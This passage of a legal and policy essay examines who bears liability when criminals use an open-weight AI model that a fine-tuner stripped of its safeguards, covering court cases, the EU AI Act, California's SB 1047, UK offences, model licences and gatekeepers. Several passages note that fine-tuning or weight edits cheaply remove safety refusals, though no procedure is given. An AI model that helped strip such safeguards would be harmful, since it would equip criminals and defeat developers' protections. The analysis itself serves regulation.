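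The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated Islamic State like their billions of other users. Nothing connected their services specifically to the Istanbul attack. The Court left room for a different result where a supplier serves terrorists in an unusual way, or sells them goods so dangerous that an attack is foreseeable.

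*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) involved a longer chain. American gun makers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, and some dealers sell illegally to people who supply Mexican drug cartels. Mexico alleged that the makers knew this, kept supplying the rogue dealers and designed some guns to appeal to the cartels. The Court unanimously held that these allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting. It reasoned that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale the makers helped with, that failing to police dealers was at most indifference, and that the designs also appealed to law-abiding buyers.

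The Court contrasted the gun makers with a drug company that, in a 1943 case, had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have prescribed and had encouraged him to buy it. A compute provider that keeps renting chips to a named gang after confirming what the gang does with them looks more like the drug company than like Cox or Twitter. The developer in the invented case is closer to the gun makers, since it supplies everybody on the same terms and cannot identify any criminal user. A fine-tuner who advertises help with extortion, if anyone can find them, is the easiest to hold liable under these decisions.

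Victims can still sue a developer for its own carelessness. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a 2005 statute bars most ordinary lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, but that statute does not cover AI developers. Victims could argue that the developer was negligent to skip $12 million of testing and filtering. They would have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care and that the criminals' free choice did not break the chain of causation.

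### A tool its makers could not withdraw

Tornado Cash is software that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an observer cannot easily link the deposit to the withdrawal. The core programs run on the Ethereum blockchain, and in 2020 their developers permanently gave up the power to change or delete them. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from using Tornado Cash. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the software, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

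The programs kept running despite the sanctions. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because programs that nobody can change are not "property" it can sanction. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The court found that nobody could own or control the Tornado Cash programs. Its ruling would probably not protect an open-weight developer, which can't recall its model either but usually claims to own the weights and grants licences to use them. A state can also sanction the company itself.

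Prosecutors instead charged one of the software's developers, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They stressed that he and his partners still ran the website through which most people reached the software and could have added checks there. In 2025 a jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), the judge has postponed a retrial on those two charges until 26 April 2027, and Storm's request for an acquittal was still pending in August 2026. He also awaits sentencing on the conviction, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a group that campaigns for developers of such software.

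The Fund has told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. That seems overstated, since the conviction rests on a licensing law for businesses that transmit money. But the case suggests that prosecutors who wanted to charge an AI developer would start with whatever it still controls, such as its download page or the paid service through which it runs the same model. A company that published its weights and then shut everything else down would give them fewer grounds for a charge. That is awkward, because a developer that keeps some control can also prevent some harm.

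### Measuring an alteration by its computing

Lawmakers can decide in advance who is responsible for an altered model, rather than leaving courts to decide after the harm. The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", but does not make clear when someone who alters a model becomes a provider.

The European Commission (2025) tried to fill this gap with guidelines under which whoever alters a model becomes a new provider only if the change is significant. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission will treat an alteration that used more than a third of the computing used to train the original as a sign of such a change. The new provider's duties then cover only the alteration. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the altered one is too, which brings extra duties to assess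 and reduce that risk.

A common estimate of the computing used to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the developer in the invented case trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Since fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, a fine-tuner would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross it.

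| Alteration | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to stop refusing | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0002% |
| Training for as long as O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models | 305 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% |
| Adapting the model to medicine | 50 billion | 2.1 × 10²² | 1% |
| Teaching it dozens of new languages | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 120% |

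The fine-tuner who strips the safeguards uses one five-hundred-thousandth of the computing needed to count as a provider, and those who edit the weights directly may do no training at all. Only the language project, which might be entirely harmless, uses enough computing to pass that threshold.

Many developers do not publish how much computing they used. Freshfields explains that if a fine-tuner doesn't know the amount and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 8,000 times what our fine-tuner needed.

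A lower threshold would not separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning, because a hobbyist uses exactly as much computing to train the model on 10 million tokens of medical notes as on 10 million tokens of answers to criminals' questions. The relative threshold also rises with the size of the original training run. Stronger models usually take more computing to train, so fine-tuners of the models that are most dangerous without safeguards are the least likely to reach the threshold.

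In the Commission's defence, a provider's ordinary duties are mostly to document the model and its training data, and having thousands of hobbyists do this would not prevent much crime. The computing threshold is also only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly changed its systemic risk.

If the fine-tuner does not become a provider, the guidelines do not state who is responsible for the alteration. Orrick infers that the original developer is, unless the fine-tuner puts the model on the market under its own name. But the Act does not require fine-tuners to tell the developer what they changed. Orrick advises developers to require this by contract, but that does not help with anonymous downloaders. The guidelines also do not settle whether several small alterations by the same person are counted together.

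### Measuring an alteration by its risk

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping the computing threshold and adding a check on risk. A fine-tuner would consider what could go wrong with the altered model, using an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. The fine-tuner would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the check revealed a major new risk.

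Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that trains another developer's powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers have duties under the AI Act, nobody has to test the resulting bot, because the original developer did not make it. Hacker and Holweg also consider treating every alteration as substantial until tests show otherwise. They think this fits the Act's purpose but would be too much work for small companies. Exempting all small alterations would be simpler, but even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

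Stripping a model's safeguards would clearly count as a major new risk. An anonymous uploader would not bother to check whether a change met that test, but a regulator could apply it afterwards. The drawback is that everybody else would have less certainty, since someone who weakened the safeguards by accident might learn they were a provider only after a regulator disagreed with their assessment.

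Hacker and Holweg also want developers to keep the original version of a model, so that investigators can compare it with the altered one. If the original behaves well in standard tests, they would generally attribute the fault to whoever altered or applied it, with exceptions for cases such as foreseeable misuse. Open weights make the comparison easy, since anyone can download both versions. But if someone has removed the model's safeguards, the original passes only because it still has them, so the case against the developer would depend mostly on the exception for foreseeable misuse.

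Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers new products from 9 December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also adds to the danger.

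Read literally, this could penalise a careful developer. If the developer's risk assessment predicted that people would strip the safeguards, a fine-tuner who did so could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. Hacker and Holweg would avoid separate tests by treating anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act as a new manufacturer under the directive. This would make the fine-tuner responsible if their risk check were used, but relying on the Commission's computing threshold alone would bring that threshold's flaw into liability law.

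The directive also excludes free and open-source software that somebody develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a stripped model and takes no money for it would probably avoid liability under the directive, provided the licence counts as open source. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker claim to the exclusion, because it is arguably acting commercially. A business that builds excluded software into its own product can be liable for the software's defects. So the hospital supplier that uses an altered model could be easier to hold liable under the directive than the person who altered it.

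The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, so most fraud victims in the invented case could not use it, nor could a company that paid a ransom.

Where it applies, the directive protects suppliers less than the American decisions do. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, as when a hacker exploits a security flaw. Victims would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. They could argue that safeguards anyone can remove are a defect. The developer could reply that Hossain and colleagues removed the safeguards from every open-weight model they tested, so nobody could reasonably expect better.

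### Following a model's descendants

In 2024, California's legislature tried to make original developers responsible for most altered copies of their models. Its bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A fine-tuner would have counted as the developer of an altered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

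That is 30 per cent of the computing behind the smallest model the bill covered, close to the EU's one third. But SB 1047 also settled who would answer for smaller alterations, which the Commission did not. The original developer would have remained responsible for a stripped copy. The bill would also have required compute providers to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

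Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.

SB 1047 would have required the party with the most influence before release to take reasonable care, rather than to pay for all harm. But nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. A court might have accepted filtering and a staged release, or it might have decided that the developer should not have published the weights. Companies worried about the second ruling could have stopped releasing open models. The bill also would not have covered the hypothetical case, because $100 million of harm a year is well below its threshold for cyberattacks.

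A clause in an American defence bill goes much further in covering models derived from another model. Existing law bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer, or companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1651 of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would add ten more Chinese companies by name, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), along with any "derivative model" of their AI.

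The bill defines this as a model derived "in whole or in material part from another artificial intelligence model". Fine-tuning, compression, merging and distillation all count, however little computing they take. The definition does not depend on what the alteration did. An American company that strengthened the safeguards on Alibaba's Qwen could not sell the result to the Pentagon, while a version of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed would not fall under the clause.

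The bill would also treat a company that produces such derivatives as a "covered artificial intelligence company", so a firm that once released a fine-tuned Qwen might be barred from supplying the department with even its unrelated models. The bill does not define "material part", so it is unclear whether a model trained on a dataset containing a few thousand answers from Qwen would count as a derivative. Section 1652 would help a little by requiring contractors to disclose the origin and lineage of the models they supply, but a contractor may not know where all its training data came from.

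The clause is not yet law. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The clause would also not make anyone compensate victims, because it only restricts what the military buys.

### Making it a crime to build or supply the altered tool

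Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets fine-tuners directly. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for use in creating sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, which seems broad enough to include model weights. Osborne Clarke notes that the law applies to companies as well as individuals, and that directors who agreed to a company's offence or knowingly ignored it also commit the offence.

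The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the government had still not brought this offence into force by late July.

The offence has no computing threshold, so a person who adapts an image model with a few hundred pictures on a home computer commits it just as a large laboratory would. Liability also depends on what each party did and knew. The developer of a general image model did not make it for this use, but the fine-tuner adapted it for that purpose. Someone accused of supplying the altered model has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A host commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and, once it found out, promptly removed the file. Unlike Cox, a host that learns about such a model and does nothing loses its protection.

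Prosecution is harder when somebody strips an image model of all its safeguards with no particular use in mind. The model may produce abuse images along with other images, but prosecutors would have to show that the person adapted it to produce abuse images.

This approach works well for abuse images because nearly everyone who makes them is committing a crime. Software that breaks into computers also has lawful users, so Britain's older law on hacking tools depends more on the supplier's state of mind. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending somebody to use it for hacking, or to supply it believing somebody is likely to. The maximum sentence is two years.

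A fine-tuner who uploads a model "for offensive cyber" could face this charge, although one who had security testers in mind would have a defence. The base developer's liability depends on whether "likely" refers to a particular downloader or to anyone. If it means anyone, the offence could cover the release of almost any capable open-weight model and many ordinary tools that security professionals share.

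## Whether a licence can pass responsibility to users

A developer that fears being held responsible for other people's crimes can forbid those crimes in the model's licence. A use-restricting licence lets people copy, alter and share a model if they avoid a list of banned uses and pass the same restrictions on to anyone who gets the model from them. If they break the terms, they can lose that permission and have to stop using the model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences as a "legally enforceable" complement to legislation.

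### What the licences allow and forbid

The best-known family of AI licences is OpenRAIL (Open Responsible AI Licences). According to the RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses*, these allow free access, reuse and redistribution as long as the use restrictions always apply, including to derivatives. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, with a separate acceptable use policy that lists the banned uses. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which come from ordinary open-source software, ban no uses.

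| | OpenRAIL | Llama | MIT and Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Allowed |
| Banned uses | A list that varies, such as harassment, harmful disinformation and breaking the law | A longer list, which also covers military uses | None |
| Duty when sharing the model | Include the use restrictions | Include Meta's agreement | Keep the licence text and notices |

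Each licence's list of banned uses reflects what its developer worried about. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) compared seven licences clause by clause in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. The OpenRAIL licence for the language model BLOOM restricted medical advice but had no clause on military use, while Llama 2's policy banned work on military weapons and surveillance. An army could therefore break one developer's terms by doing something another allowed.

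Several leading developers have released models under licences that do not restrict use. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*). OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and Z.AI chose MIT for GLM-5 in 2026. On Hugging Face, the share of licensed models with use restrictions fell from 24 per cent in January 2024 to about 12 per cent in the 2025 count, although the number of such models grew.

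### Meta's answer to military use of Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had turned an early Llama model into a chatbot for military work. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. A few days later, Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from the policy's ban on military use.

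The policy gave Meta a ready answer for reporters and politicians. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes Meta using it that way before. When a US agency asked whether open models could make systems in areas such as health care and housing less fair, Meta cited the Llama 2 policy's ban on certain high-risk uses. If Meta had released the model under Apache 2.0, it could not have called the Chinese project unauthorised, but the researchers could still have built the same chatbot.

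A developer may want a licence for any of four reasons: to distance itself publicly from misuse, to defend itself against victims' claims, to show a court that it was careful, or to sue users who break the terms.

A licence offers almost no defence against victims, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A pensioner whose savings the criminals stole never agreed to the licence. Under the MIT and Apache licences, users take the software "as is" and give up most claims against its maker, but those clauses don't bind victims either. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

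A contract can still decide which company ends up paying. Llama's licence requires users to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues Meta over how they used the model. If a hospital supplier accepts those terms and its product injures a patient, the patient can sue Meta, but Meta can try to recover the money from the supplier. Such a clause is of little use against an anonymous fine-tuner.

A legislature can also give the licence more weight than contract law does. Under Colorado's exception for unintended uses, for example, a licence's list of banned uses would help to prove what the developer intended.

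A licence has mixed value as evidence of care. A ban on criminal use helps to show that the developer did not want the crimes, but the Supreme Court's decisions on suppliers already protect a developer that treats everybody alike. In a negligence case, the court would ask what the developer did to reduce the danger, and a licence term that criminals ignore does not reduce it much. The ban could even hurt the developer, because a company that prohibited the use of its model to write malware can hardly claim that it never expected anyone to try.

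### Whether a developer could enforce the terms

The computer scientist Henderson and the law professor Lemley doubt that most developers could enforce their terms in an American court. Open-source licences usually rely on copyright. A person who breaks the licence's conditions loses permission to copy the software, and the owner can then sue for infringement even if that person never signed a contract. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people need no permission to copy them, so the developer can't sue for copyright infringement when they break the licence.

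American copyright requires a human author. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Ordinary software is different because its machine code is a translation of instructions that a programmer wrote. Copyright also excludes purely functional things, and weights may be just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. The developer probably owns the small program that comes with the weights, but anyone can run the weights with other software.

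The argument depends on American law. The European Union, for example, has a separate right that protects databases, though it is unclear whether that right covers model weights.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer would have to rely on a contract. Meta probably creates one by making people accept its terms before they download Llama from its official pages. Somebody who downloads a copy that another user uploaded without the terms hasn't agreed to them. In the invented case, the fine-tuner may have accepted the developer's terms, but the criminals got the model from the fine-tuner. They are not parties to that agreement, though they would be infringers if copyright protected the weights.

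Even a valid contract might fail, because federal copyright law can override state contract claims that protect the same rights as copyright. Courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996, a federal appeals court enforced the terms that came with a database on disk, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties. In 2022, another federal appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court thought the site was in effect trying to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on harmful uses is more likely to survive than a ban on building competing models, because it restricts how people use a model rather than whether they may copy it.

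Llama 3.2's terms also forbid users to circumvent or remove its safety measures, which seems to cover the fine-tuner in the hypothetical case. But the federal law against hacking would probably not help enforce this ban. A person who strips safeguards from downloaded weights has not broken into anything, because the developer already gave them the whole model.

Even if a developer won, it would recover only its own losses, which are hard to prove, and not the victims' $100 million. In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its bans on harmful use. Meta sent takedown requests when the first Llama leaked, but gave up as copies spread and people contested the requests. Many developers also have a reason not to sue because they trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, and a court that enforced the developers' terms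 might enforce the websites' terms too.

### What the licences' supporters reply

McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 that licences can cover uses of AI that legislators have not yet addressed. A developer can also tailor a licence to the weaknesses of a particular model. For example, a translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for reading a menu but dangerous for reading a medical record, and that distinction would be hard to write into a general law.

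Others who support the licences expect less from the courts. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who helped to design OpenRAIL, defends it as a social institution that could set norms for sharing models responsibly. Henderson and Lemley provide some support for this, citing research that people feel they ought to keep contracts even when the law would not enforce them. A company with lawyers may also obey terms of doubtful enforceability to avoid a lawsuit. But norms and caution work on people who care about their reputation, not on an extortion gang that is already willing to break much more serious rules.

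The licensing lawyer Kyle Mitchell falls somewhere in between. In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (2023), he challenged the idea that a vague ethical term has no legal effect, but he also criticised the drafting of one OpenRAIL licence. The licence requires people who share the model to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreements, but doesn't specify who may enforce them. If a fine-tuner passes the model to a criminal, the original developer might have no claim against the criminal unless a court treats the developer as an intended beneficiary of the agreement between the other two. Mitchell wondered how far the drafters wanted to express ethical concern and how far they wanted to pursue offenders.

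By 2025, McDuff and colleagues had moved closer to the critics on practical matters. They wrote that no court had tested the clauses and that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking". Software can detect a licensed model inside a program, but not whether someone uses the program for harassment. McDuff and colleagues suggested hidden marks that identify a model or its outputs, and public channels for reporting violations. They cited Henderson and Lemley's paper but did not answer its argument about copyright.

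### Restrictions that vanish downstream

The duty to pass the terms on works only if people obey it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues measured how often they do in *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026). They traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model trained on it, to an application on GitHub. They identified each model's training data from its model page and searched the applications' code to find which models they called. They then sorted the licence labels into seven categories by the kind of duty each imposes.

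The researchers found that 62 per cent of the chains included at least one item with no clear licence. Among the rest, licences written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, were kept from model to application only 4.2 per cent of the time. Applications usually had a permissive licence such as MIT instead. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an OpenRAIL licence, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped it. The researchers call this licence laundering.

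An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found an even lower figure. It followed popular models into about 136,000 software projects, and only 0.4 per cent of the links from models with AI-specific licences kept that type of licence. It counted 35.5 per cent of all links between models and projects as breaking the model's terms, but that rate depends heavily on how the researchers encoded the rules. It was 3.2 per cent when they used a European Commission compatibility table, which lacks rules for AI licences.

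A missing label also doesn't prove a breach. Some applications contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where its original licence may still be displayed. Whether such an application has to repeat the terms depends on the licence. The 2026 sample covers popular models whose makers declared their training data, and only about 7 per cent of models on Hugging Face have such a declaration. Neither study measured how many people used the models in banned ways.

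The more relevant evidence for the invented case is about models built from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) followed families of such models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to drift from restrictive to permissive. Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL licences were mostly near the start of this drift. The study concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. That seems fair, although some uploaders may pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the old one.

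### The European exemption for open-source models

European law gives some developers a reason to leave the restrictions out of their licences. The AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which include the most powerful ones. The model in the invented case falls below the 10²⁵ training operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer could use the exemption if its licence qualified.

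To qualify, a licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. Llama's 700-million-user clause therefore disqualifies it, whatever Meta does about the banned uses. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet the licence condition, but the developer must also publish information about the model and not charge for it.

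It is harder to tell whether OpenRAIL qualifies for the exemption. The guidelines seem to allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. A ban on building weapons might therefore be acceptable, but a long list that also covers medical advice and automated contracts might not. McDuff and colleagues accept that use restrictions contradict the traditional freedom to run software for any purpose. A cautious developer that wants the exemption will choose the MIT licence. That may disappoint French officials, since a government centre that advises on digital regulation prefers open models whose licences forbid unethical uses.

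The exemption saves only some paperwork, so it probably did not drive the move to MIT and Apache licences by itself. But European law encourages developers to leave out a list of banned uses, and a regulator should not treat its absence as a sign of carelessness.

### How much credit a licence deserves

Giving a developer much credit for the wording of its licence alone could make it less careful. Suppose the developer in the invented case will take its $12 million of precautions because a regulator is certain to fine it $40 million if it doesn't. If the regulator cuts the fine by three quarters for anyone with a strict licence, the developer can save almost $2 million by paying a lawyer $20,000 for the licence, skipping the precautions and paying a $10 million fine.

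A developer that enforces its licence terms deserves more credit. It could search Hugging Face and other hosts for copies with the terms removed, report them, and warn inference providers. Jewitt and colleagues advise owners who need compliance to add measures such as gated access, which requires people to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading. This would give the developer a record of who downloaded the original, but not of who got a copy elsewhere.

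Hosts sometimes act on licence terms. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face staff cited the underlying project's licence when removing a model relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. It is unclear who asked for the removal. The case suggests that a licence can give a host a convenient reason to remove a model, and that the reason may have little to do with preventing crime.

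A developer can also suspend customers of any paid service it runs. OpenAI suspended the maker of a chatbot that imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips because the chatbot broke OpenAI's usage policies. A company that publishes its weights can do the same, but only to customers of its own service.

The credit should depend on how much harm the work prevents. If the developer's reports got the stripped copy removed before the criminals found it, the criminals might need another month to find a replacement. That delay would prevent about $6.7 million of harm, a twelfth of the $80 million that stripping adds in a year. Reports made after the criminals had downloaded the copy would prevent none of this group's harm, and the developer would find little to report on a host that already screens its uploads. A regulator could ask for a log of the violations the developer discovered,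 when it reported them and what happened next. The regulator should not count action against researchers who strip a model to test it, because Llama 3.2's ban on removing safeguards makes no exception for them and punishing them would make dangerous models harder to recognise.

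## Finding out which links can be reached

Offering a developer a smaller fine in return for policing its licence works only if the developer would otherwise have to pay the full fine. A company abroad with no offices, bank accounts or customers in the country could ignore both fines.

Reachability is the chance that a deterrer can identify a party, get power over it and change its conduct. The power can be indirect, through something the party depends on, such as a bank or a chip supplier. The party must also have enough to lose and be able to do what the deterrer wants. For the invented case, suppose the chances are as follows, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

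| Party | Identified | Within the deterrer's power | Has enough to lose | Able to comply | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (foreign) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Developer (if domestic) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuner | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Host | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Compute provider | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

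The developer's figures are for precautions before its next release. If a court ordered it to recall weights it had already published, it could not comply in any country. The host's figures drop by a tenth because it can't always tell which uploads are stripped models, and the compute provider's drop by a fifth because it may rent out its machines through an affiliate abroad.

Only the threat of prison gives the fine-tuner enough to lose, because they could not pay a fine large enough to deter them. The fine-tuner collects $50,000 a year in donations and has a 5 per cent chance of being punished, so a fine would have to exceed $1 million to outweigh the donations ($50,000 ÷ 0.05). But the fine-tuner owns only $100,000, including savings, so the expected fine is at most $5,000. The 5 per cent in the table is therefore the chance that investigators find the fine-tuner and a court stops the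 uploads, rather than the chance that a fine deters them beforehand. Prison does not depend on what the fine-tuner can pay, but Nagin's review of the evidence suggests that longer sentences add little deterrence when the chance of capture is this low.

Verifying every uploader's identity would raise the chance of punishment to 50 per cent at most, since the fine-tuner may live somewhere the state has no power. The necessary fine would then be just over $100,000, slightly more than the fine-tuner owns.

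### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers

When the state can't reach a wrongdoer, it can turn to somebody whose help the wrongdoer needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, mainly professionals such as the lawyers and accountants of dishonest companies.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to step in. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman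 also considered the burden on innocent third parties, such as honest clients who face more suspicious accountants.

The criminals and the fine-tuner in the invented case easily satisfy the condition about penalties. Hugging Face's uneven removal of models built for hacking suggests that hosts have some reason to act without a legal threat, but not enough. Detection costs the host 12 cents per dollar of harm avoided, which seems reasonable, but it costs the compute provider 80 cents, which is harder to justify.

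The reliability condition is the hardest to meet, because criminals can switch to another host or to their own hardware. The developer is a more reliable gatekeeper for its own model, but it can't stop criminals from using somebody else's. None of these parties could prevent all the misconduct, so a deterrer that took the condition literally would hold nobody responsible. It seems more sensible to ask how much harm a gatekeeper's refusal would prevent before the criminals found an alternative.

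Kraakman also distinguished between the jobs a gatekeeper can do. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches a client closely over a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. A host that deletes models with certain labels acts as a bouncer. An inference provider, which sees every request, could be a chaperone. A compute provider would make a poor chaperone because it cannot see what its customers' models are doing, but it could turn away customers with false identities or report suspicious ones.

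Badly designed liability can discourage gatekeepers from looking for misconduct. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases. In 1991 the online service CompuServe won because the court believed, wrongly, that it could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with greater liability, because Prodigy did screen messages. That court recognised that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision with a statute the following year. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI if it held hosts that test uploads liable for whatever their tests missed, but left alone hosts that never test.

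### How researchers found spam's weak point

Sellers who advertised through junk email also relied on a chain of suppliers in many countries. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced that chain to find which supplier would be hardest to replace.

Between August and October 2010, researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. Their software visited the sites and grouped those that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software by the business behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders. For 76 purchases they learned which bank had received the money, and only 13 banks had handled all 76.

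To estimate how much damage the loss of a supplier would do, they considered what a replacement would cost and how much revenue the business would lose while it looked for one. A supplier with a large market share may still be easy to replace, as their results show:

| Supplier | Concentration | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | One Russian company registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains | Many names cost less than $1 each, and about 900 registrars sold the main international ones |
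| Web host | One Romanian company hosted over 10 per cent of the web servers | New servers were available on demand, some for $30 a month |
| Bank | Three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the advertised goods | A new account took days or weeks, and few banks accepted such customers |

The researchers kept ordering from the main sellers for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

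There were only three banks, but they were hard to reach from the United States because they were in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis. Levchenko and colleagues expected that pressuring such banks directly would take longer than it would take sellers to open new accounts. They proposed instead that the American banks that issued the customers' credit cards refuse to pay the foreign banks for certain kinds of goods.

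According to Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime, brand owners later used evidence from researchers' test purchases to complain to Visa, whose contracts with banks prohibit sales of goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how the sellers' payment companies responded by trying to detect and block test purchases while letting real orders through.

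Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam did not directly sell anything. It still considered the banks an important bottleneck, and reported that one bank's Norwegian parent had confirmed dropping the customer involved.

### Looking for a scarce link in AI

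The same method gives a mixed result for open-weight AI. There are many fine-tuners and many places to store a model file. Capable base models are scarcer because they are expensive to train, but an American deterrer has trouble reaching their developers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8.

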